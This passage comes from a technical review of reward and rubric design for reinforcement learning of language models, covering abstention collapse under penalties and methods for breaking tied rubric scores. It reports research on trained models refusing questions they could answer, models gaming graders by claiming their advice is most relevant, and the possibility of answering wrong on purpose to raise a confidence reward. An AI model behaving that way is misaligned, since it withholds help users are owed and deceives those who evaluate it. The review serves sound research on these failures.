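A policy trained only on penalties could learn to produce nearly blank answers, like the blank page that earned half marks in the delivery example. Similarly, the try-on model trained on rubrics learned to blur the fabric, probably because a smooth surface has no fine pattern to get wrong.

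The clearest experiments on text use short factual questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer scores 0. If a model is right with probability $q$, answering earns $q - \lambda(1-q)$ points on average, so it should answer whenever $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4.5$, it should answer when it is more than 82% likely to be right.

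Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Abstention as an Action* that training can make a model stop answering questions it would usually get right. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. They then tested it on 500 separate questions that it could usually answer. In all three training runs, its median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

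Because of the penalties on hard questions, the model had learned not to answer easy ones. In a control experiment, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. Questions share much of what determines whether the model answers, so it did not learn to decline only those on which it expected to lose points. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar spillover in safety training, where refusals learned on harmful requests can spread to harmless ones.

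A KL penalty might seem to prevent this by keeping the policy close to the base model. Let $p$ be the probability of answering a question, $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, $v_0$ the base model's log-odds, and $m$ the expected score from answering. Training then pushes $v$ with a force of

$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[m - \beta(v-v_0)\bigr]$$

The second term in the brackets pulls the policy back towards the base model. But the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both terms, so when $p$ falls to 0.001, both are about a thousandth of what they would otherwise be. The pull is therefore very weak once the model has stopped answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

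GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose only one of 16 attempts gives an answer and the other 15 decline. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer's advantage is about +3.9 if right and −3.9 if wrong, whatever $\lambda$ is. The effective penalty becomes 1, so the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of 82%.

The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering collapsed within ten steps, stayed low for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on many of the questions. Not every penalty causes a collapse, either. Two earlier systems, TruthRL and TIAR, reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues point out that both used $\lambda = 1$, and that their training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything gained points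 on average.

### Paying for something besides caution

Researchers have tried several ways to stop a model from declining too often. *KARL* (2026) also found that fixed rewards for correct, wrong and declined answers can drive a model into an "abstention trap" early in training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for declining during training. The reward is larger for questions the model is likely to get wrong, and it is lowered when the model declines too often overall.

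Penalising every refusal can cause the opposite problem. When *KnowRL* (2025) changed the reward for declining to −1, refusals rose at first, then fell sharply as wrong answers surged. The model had learned to guess because declining always lost it points.

Che and colleagues propose requiring the model to answer every question during training and report its confidence, so that developers can withhold low-confidence answers afterward. The reward has one part for a correct answer and another for accurate confidence. With both parts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer once deployed rose from 47% to about 80%.

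The separate reward for correct answers is essential, because without it the model could raise its score by getting hard questions wrong on purpose. The confidence score is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $c$ is the reported confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.4 averages 0.76, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 gets a perfect 1.

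These experiments bear on rubrics only indirectly. The models were small, and in the main experiment their first word determined whether they answered or declined. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals written in free text. When a question is open-ended, a model can also partly evade it by making fewer or vaguer claims, without refusing.

Rewards for factual accuracy in long answers have to deal with this. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) counts an answer's claims, $T$, and the number that are supported, $F$. Its reward is

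$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The first term measures precision, the second pays for detail and the third for overall quality. Compare an answer with 20 claims, all supported, with one that has 50 claims, 40 of them supported. Precision alone favours the shorter answer, at 0.95 against 0.78. If the judge treats them alike, the longer answer wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.25. How much detail is worth an extra error is a decision that counting errors can't make.

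Even a reward with some protection against short answers may not prevent this drift. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward that combined the same kind of precision term with a relevance term. With less training than the original work used, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a second set of questions, about a tenth of the published gains. The answers also became less detailed.

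### Faultless answers and unlisted errors

Counting errors can't show which of two faultless answers is better, even if every answer makes a serious attempt. This mattered little for the try-on images, because IEC's judge was still finding about five errors in a typical image at the peak of training. It matters more when strong language models answer advice questions, where several answers may have no errors but one has a much better idea, as in the delivery example.

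These rubrics also don't penalize errors that no criterion covers. Naming faults helps with the ones the rubric's author foresees, as when ProRubric's failure clauses penalized a needless test. Some rubrics take their criteria from past mistakes, and Chen and colleagues call these "error-inductive". But a policy in training can develop faults that earlier models didn't have.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) updates the penalties during training. When a penalty no longer distinguishes between answers, a model rewrites it to catch subtler or partial forms of the same fault. Every answer that triggered the old wording should also trigger the new one. For example, a penalty for inventing a source could also cover a vague appeal to "studies" that don't exist.

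This keeps a penalty useful for longer, but the rewritten criterion must keep its original objective, so it can't cover an unrelated fault. The same instructions apply to penalties worded "fails to …". Widening "fails to mention the risks of overcorrection" to catch incomplete mentions would require answers to include more of the content the rubric's author chose, even when an answer has a good reason to leave it out.

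## How can a rubric reward answers its author did not foresee?

A constraint rubric can give the supplier plan full marks, but if the author's plan also gets full marks, training won't favour the better one, because tied scores give GRPO no training signal. To reward an unforeseen improvement, a developer needs some way to score better answers above good ones when both meet all the original criteria.

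### How often good answers tie

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, counted ties while training Qwen3-8B on prompts ranging from mathematics to dialogue. In 24.5% of 32,653 groups of eight answers, all eight had exactly the same score. Every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of those tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%, so ties came mostly from rubrics that every answer largely satisfied. But every answer also scored at least 0.8 in about 69% of the groups without a tie.

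Answers with equal scores can differ in quality. *RuACT* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and checked each criterion against groups of eight answers. All eight passed in 35.7% of cases and all eight failed in another 25.2%, so most criteria had no effect on the advantages. In a separate test on the untrained model, a second judge scored how well each answer met criteria that all eight had passed, and the scores differed for 71% of those criteria.

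Such ties matter more when training pushes the policy hard towards high scores. Zhang and colleagues analyse this with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of an answer with score $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. If the base model's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of the trained policy's answers that score above $c$ is

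$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}-e^{c/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta}-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top tenth of scores and less than 1% from the bottom half. Errors in judging the top tenth therefore largely determine what the model writes, and misjudging poor answers hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward ranking only the top tenth correctly can come close to the best possible win rate when the trained policy is a moderate distance from the base model.

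### Learning from pairs of excellent answers

Their remedy is to draw new criteria from the differences between strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the question alone, then scores a pool of answers from models stronger than the one being trained. It compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or rewrites criteria to capture what distinguishes them. GPT-4.1 then uses the revised rubric to choose the next two answers to compare.

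The table shows how often each rubric identified the better of two answers by Qwen3-8B. It also shows how Qwen3-8B-Base, an earlier version of that model, scored on HealthBench after training on medical rubrics made the same way.

| Rubric | Better answer chosen | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.3% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 0.316 |
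| Revised with four pairs from a stronger model | 49.2% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four pairs from several strong models | 47.9% | 0.351 |

Ties counted as wrong choices, so an accuracy below 50% isn't worse than guessing. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided which answer was better, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4.1. The HealthBench scores are more independent, and they also improved most when the pairs came from several strong models. Training with those rubrics also ran longer before quality began to fall.

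In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied. Comparing them produced a new criterion requiring the answer to mention urgent imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan, to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer met it. The revised rubric rewards a merit the first draft missed, but it does so by requiring more content. The most common type of revision to the medical rubrics (16.7%) required answers to state or justify something explicitly. Only 5.6% of revisions broadened a criterion to accept more than one approach.

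If a strong model had written the supplier plan, this method could add a criterion for finding the supplier problem and also relax the warehouse criterion. If no model in the pool had produced that plan, the rubric would still give it no credit. The revisions also stop before training starts, so the rubric can saturate again once the policy writes answers as good as the best in the pool.

### Adding criteria during training

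*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that keeps comparing answers as the policy changes. For each question, it pairs eight of the current policy's answers with eight from a control model, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. Another model lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria are added to the rubric for that step.

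Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions.

| Training criteria | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
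| OnlineRubrics, untrained model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing two answers worked better than inspecting one. But the human-written rubrics raised the raw win rate by 16 points without improving the length-adjusted rate, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain. On the length-adjusted rate, OnlineRubrics is only 2.4 to 3.5 points ahead of the human-written rubrics, and a fixed list of general requirements does about as well as the version that uses the previous policy.

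Some of the added criteria are more open than the originals. One question asks for an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal, a chemical the user already has. The experts' rubric gives 5 points for including glyoxal as the starting material. OnlineRubrics added a 4-point criterion under which glyoxal is preferred, but another starting material is acceptable if the answer strongly justifies it on cost or safety. The warehouse criterion needed an exception like this. But the method never removes criteria, so a plan with a better starting material could earn the new 4 points and still lose the original 5.

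The instructions also require every new criterion to come from one of the two answers, and forbid the comparing model from drawing on its own knowledge. This limits the criteria to what the policy can produce, but the rubric can't reward an idea until it appears in an answer. If the policy writes the supplier plan once in 1,000 attempts, most comparisons won't include it.

*MetaRubric* points out that taking criteria from the policy's own answers also carries the risk that the rubric may drift towards whatever the policy already does. Its method therefore lets revisions clarify a criterion's wording but not change what the criterion requires. That prevents drift, but it also rules out adding a criterion for a merit the original rubric left out.

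### Training the rubric writer

In Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, one model alternates between answering questions and writing rubrics. When a group of answers gets nearly equal scores, RACE checks whether the answers are also nearly identical in wording and meaning. If so, it skips the group. Otherwise, it treats the rubric as the cause of the close scores and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a training example for the rubric writer.

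Let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the small gap between those two scores, and $m$ the gap under a new rubric, with the same answer first. The new rubric's reward is

$$\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)}$$

clipped between −1 and 1. A rubric therefore earns more for widening the old gap and loses points for reversing it. Suppose the old rubric gave the warehouse plan 0.90 and the supplier plan 0.86. A new rubric that puts the warehouse plan 0.2 ahead gets the maximum reward of 1, while one that correctly puts the supplier plan 0.2 ahead gets −1. The method can sharpen a correct preference, but it will also sharpen a mistaken one.

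RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for a method that alternated on a fixed schedule. Most of those benchmarks test mathematics, code or knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence about unforeseen answers to open questions. The share of groups that tied fell only slightly, from 24.2% early in training to 22.4% near the end.

Meanwhile, the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For example, one criterion for a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48 requires an area of 144. This doesn't rule out better answers, because every correct answer gives the same number. If rubrics for open questions also came to name more specific values, more of their criteria would require particular content.

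### Splitting a criterion that every answer meets

The method in *RuACT* supplements a saturated criterion with finer ones. A model proposes these from the question and the original criterion, at first without seeing any answers. The judge checks the current group of answers against them, and the method keeps up to three that some answers meet and others don't. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the finer ones share the other half, so the subject's total weight doesn't increase.

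In a test on the untrained model, using finer criteria raised a measure of contrast between answers from 0.053 to 0.365. The researchers chose the criteria on one set of answers and measured the contrast on another, so selection alone doesn't explain the gain. During training, the spread of rewards within groups rose by only about 10%.

Almost any extra criterion will break ties, even an irrelevant one, so more contrast is useful only if it favours the better answers. On 300 groups, the original rewards agreed with a separate judge's ranking 57.74% of the time, counting ties as half, and the refined rewards agreed 60.77% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the finer criteria so that they no longer matched their originals, more pairs of answers received different rewards, but agreement fell to 53.62%.

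With this refinement alone, the model's average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 57.3%. It reached 59.1% when the method also gave the model temporary guidance on criteria that no answer met. This guidance teaches the model to meet more of the rubric's existing criteria, so it doesn't help with merits the rubric's author did not foresee.

Splitting a criterion into finer ones can uncover more when the original requires a property of the answer than when it requires specific content. Splitting "recommends a second warehouse" might produce criteria about the warehouse's site, cost or opening date, but all of them would still be about a warehouse. Splitting "the plan follows from the data supplied" might produce a criterion about whether the answer checked which goods were in the late orders, which the supplier plan would meet and the author's plan would not.

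### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, the method of Yang and colleagues, hides a random share of the criteria at each training step, with the same ones hidden for every answer in a group. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ an answer's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. The answer's lead over its group is $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion disappears with probability $f$, the lead has

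$$\text{mean } (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Randomly dropping criteria shrinks all the leads by the same factor on average, and GRPO largely removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. However, leads that depend on a single criterion become less steady than leads spread over several. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability one half, a 4-point lead from one criterion and a 4-point lead from four one-point criteria both average 2 points, but their variances are 4 and 1. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion is therefore reinforced less consistently than an answer that is better in several ways.

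Hiding half the criteria raised the average score a stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science benchmark ResearchQA. The best scores at any point in training differed much less (31.2% and 31.5% on HealthBench Hard), so hiding criteria mainly slowed the later decline. Hiding near-duplicate criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes, though nearly every result comes from a single run.

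Dropout can't reward the supplier finding, because it hides criteria without adding any. If all the answers already meet every criterion, they will also meet whichever ones remain. Dropout helps with headroom indirectly. Yang and colleagues found that answers stayed more varied with dropout, which gives the other methods more to compare.

### Combining specific items with general guidelines

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* combines an inclusion checklist with constraint criteria, item by item. A model extracts a research goal and a goal-specific rubric from a published paper. The grader also has general guidelines, for example that a plan should be specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. Each rubric item earns credit only if the plan addresses it without breaking any of these guidelines, so just mentioning the item is not enough.

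Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of machine-learning goals, and they approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, judges without the rubric usually preferred the untrained model, though the tasks and models were also different. But the guidelines can only withhold credit, so an unusual plan that reaches the goal by a route the paper's researchers didn't take still fails the items that describe their route, however well it follows the guidelines.

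Rubric authors can avoid some of this by thinking about what the user wants before they list content. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the data company Surge AI read several model answers, restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and write criteria against that restatement. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward a list of beginners' vocabulary. In the delivery example, the restatement might be "fewer late deliveries at a cost the firm can afford", which no longer implies a warehouse.

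After training on about 900 of these prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model met 73.4% of the criteria on unseen prompts, up from 57.9%. The experiment didn't test the advice about intent separately, so it can't show how much that advice contributed.

Mehta and colleagues also define optional criteria for extra merit and for faults:

$$\text{reward} = \text{share of required criteria met} + \alpha\,(\text{share of bonuses earned}) - \beta\,(\text{share of penalties incurred})$$

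They set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero in their instruction-following training, so those results don't show whether bonuses work. But a bonus could reward an unforeseen idea without naming it. If the delivery example's constraint rubric gave 2 extra points for "a well-supported cause or remedy that the obvious plan misses", the supplier plan would score 10 and the author's plan 8. A bonus that named particular content would act as an inclusion criterion.

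A bonus for originality also encourages answers that merely claim to be original. Rezaei and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a model's answer includes the claim that its advice is the most relevant, and the judge accepts it. One defence is to add negative criteria. Yang and colleagues describe RIFL, which appends a fixed set that penalises known ways of gaming a rubric. Experts can also write negative criteria for particular questions, as in the glyoxal rubric, which deducts 10 points for a geometrically impossible molecule and 2 for expensive reagents. Such penalties don't reward a better idea, but they make it harder for a poor imitation to score as highly.

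### Rewriting required content as a property

The most direct remedy is to replace the named content with the purpose it serves. The table shows this change for the warehouse, the imaging criterion, and a *MetaRubric* criterion about a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure.

| Required content | Property requirement | What can now pass | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|---|
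| Recommends a second warehouse | The main measure addresses the largest cause of delay in the records | The supplier plan | What the delivery records show |
| Mentions urgent CT or MRI imaging | Explains how to confirm or rule out the most dangerous diagnosis in time | Another adequate test | Which tests are adequate, and how soon |
| Asks for the patient's location | Deals with regional differences that affect the advice | Separate schedules for each region | Whether the schedules are right and complete |

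Each rewrite makes it easier for a weak answer to pass. A plausible plan could pass despite naming the wrong cause, and an answer could pass by suggesting a test that can't detect the condition. The third case is close to one that *MetaRubric* warns about. If the criterion is "considers the patient's location" instead of "asks for the patient's location", an answer can earn the points by noting that guidelines differ between regions, without helping the patient.

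Judges can credit an answer that lacks the required content even when the criterion is specific. *MetaRubric* deleted the required content from 1,000 credited answers, and GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of them, while GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. A vaguer criterion would probably make such errors harder to notice.

Much of the standard advice on writing rubrics is to name the specific content an answer should include. Mehta and colleagues recommend putting the answer in a factual criterion so that the judge doesn't have to recall it. Rezaei and colleagues generate rubrics with a prompt that asks for enough detail for an "uninformed grader" to check each item. Naming content makes sense for facts that every correct answer must contain, but on an open question it limits the rubric to what its author knew.

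A simple calculation shows when the rewrite is worthwhile. Take pairs of answers in which only one contains the named item, and suppose the better answer has it with probability $a$. A criterion worth $w$ points then puts the better answer ahead by an average of $w(2a-1)$. If a judge applying the property requirement passes the better answer with probability $s$ and the worse one with probability $b$, the average lead is $w(s-b)$. The rewrite is better when

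$$s-b > 2a-1$$

If the better answer has the item 90% of the time ($a = 0.9$), the judge needs to pass better answers more often than worse ones by over 80 percentage points, for example by passing 95% of the better answers and fewer than 15% of the worse ones. If the better answer has the item only half the time, any margin above zero is enough. As a policy improves on the rubric's author, more of its best answers will leave out the author's items for good reasons, so $a$ falls and the case for rewriting gets stronger.

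### Someone has to recognise the better answer

All of these methods rely on a person or a model to recognise merit at some point. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to compare strong answers, and OnlineRubrics uses o3-mini. RACE uses a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to score a policy with 8 billion, so the judge probably couldn't spot a subtle improvement. Dropout relies on whoever wrote the list.

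Choosing well between ordinary answers may not be enough either. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of that ability, a conventional reward model scored 86.4 and RACE's rubrics scored 49.2. Yet the policy trained with the reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, while the policy trained with RACE averaged 73.0. During training, a policy can find answers that the test didn't include and that the reward model overrates.

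An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how comparing answers can go wrong. Their rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn full marks, but one adds the false claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, when sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues present this addition as a desirable quality missing from the rubric. A model that made the same mistake could turn the claim into a new criterion, and training would then teach the policy to repeat it.

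The comparison is safer when a result can settle it. An engineer can run two patches, and the firm could try each delivery plan for a month and count the late orders. For most questions that developers grade with rubrics, no such result is available during training.
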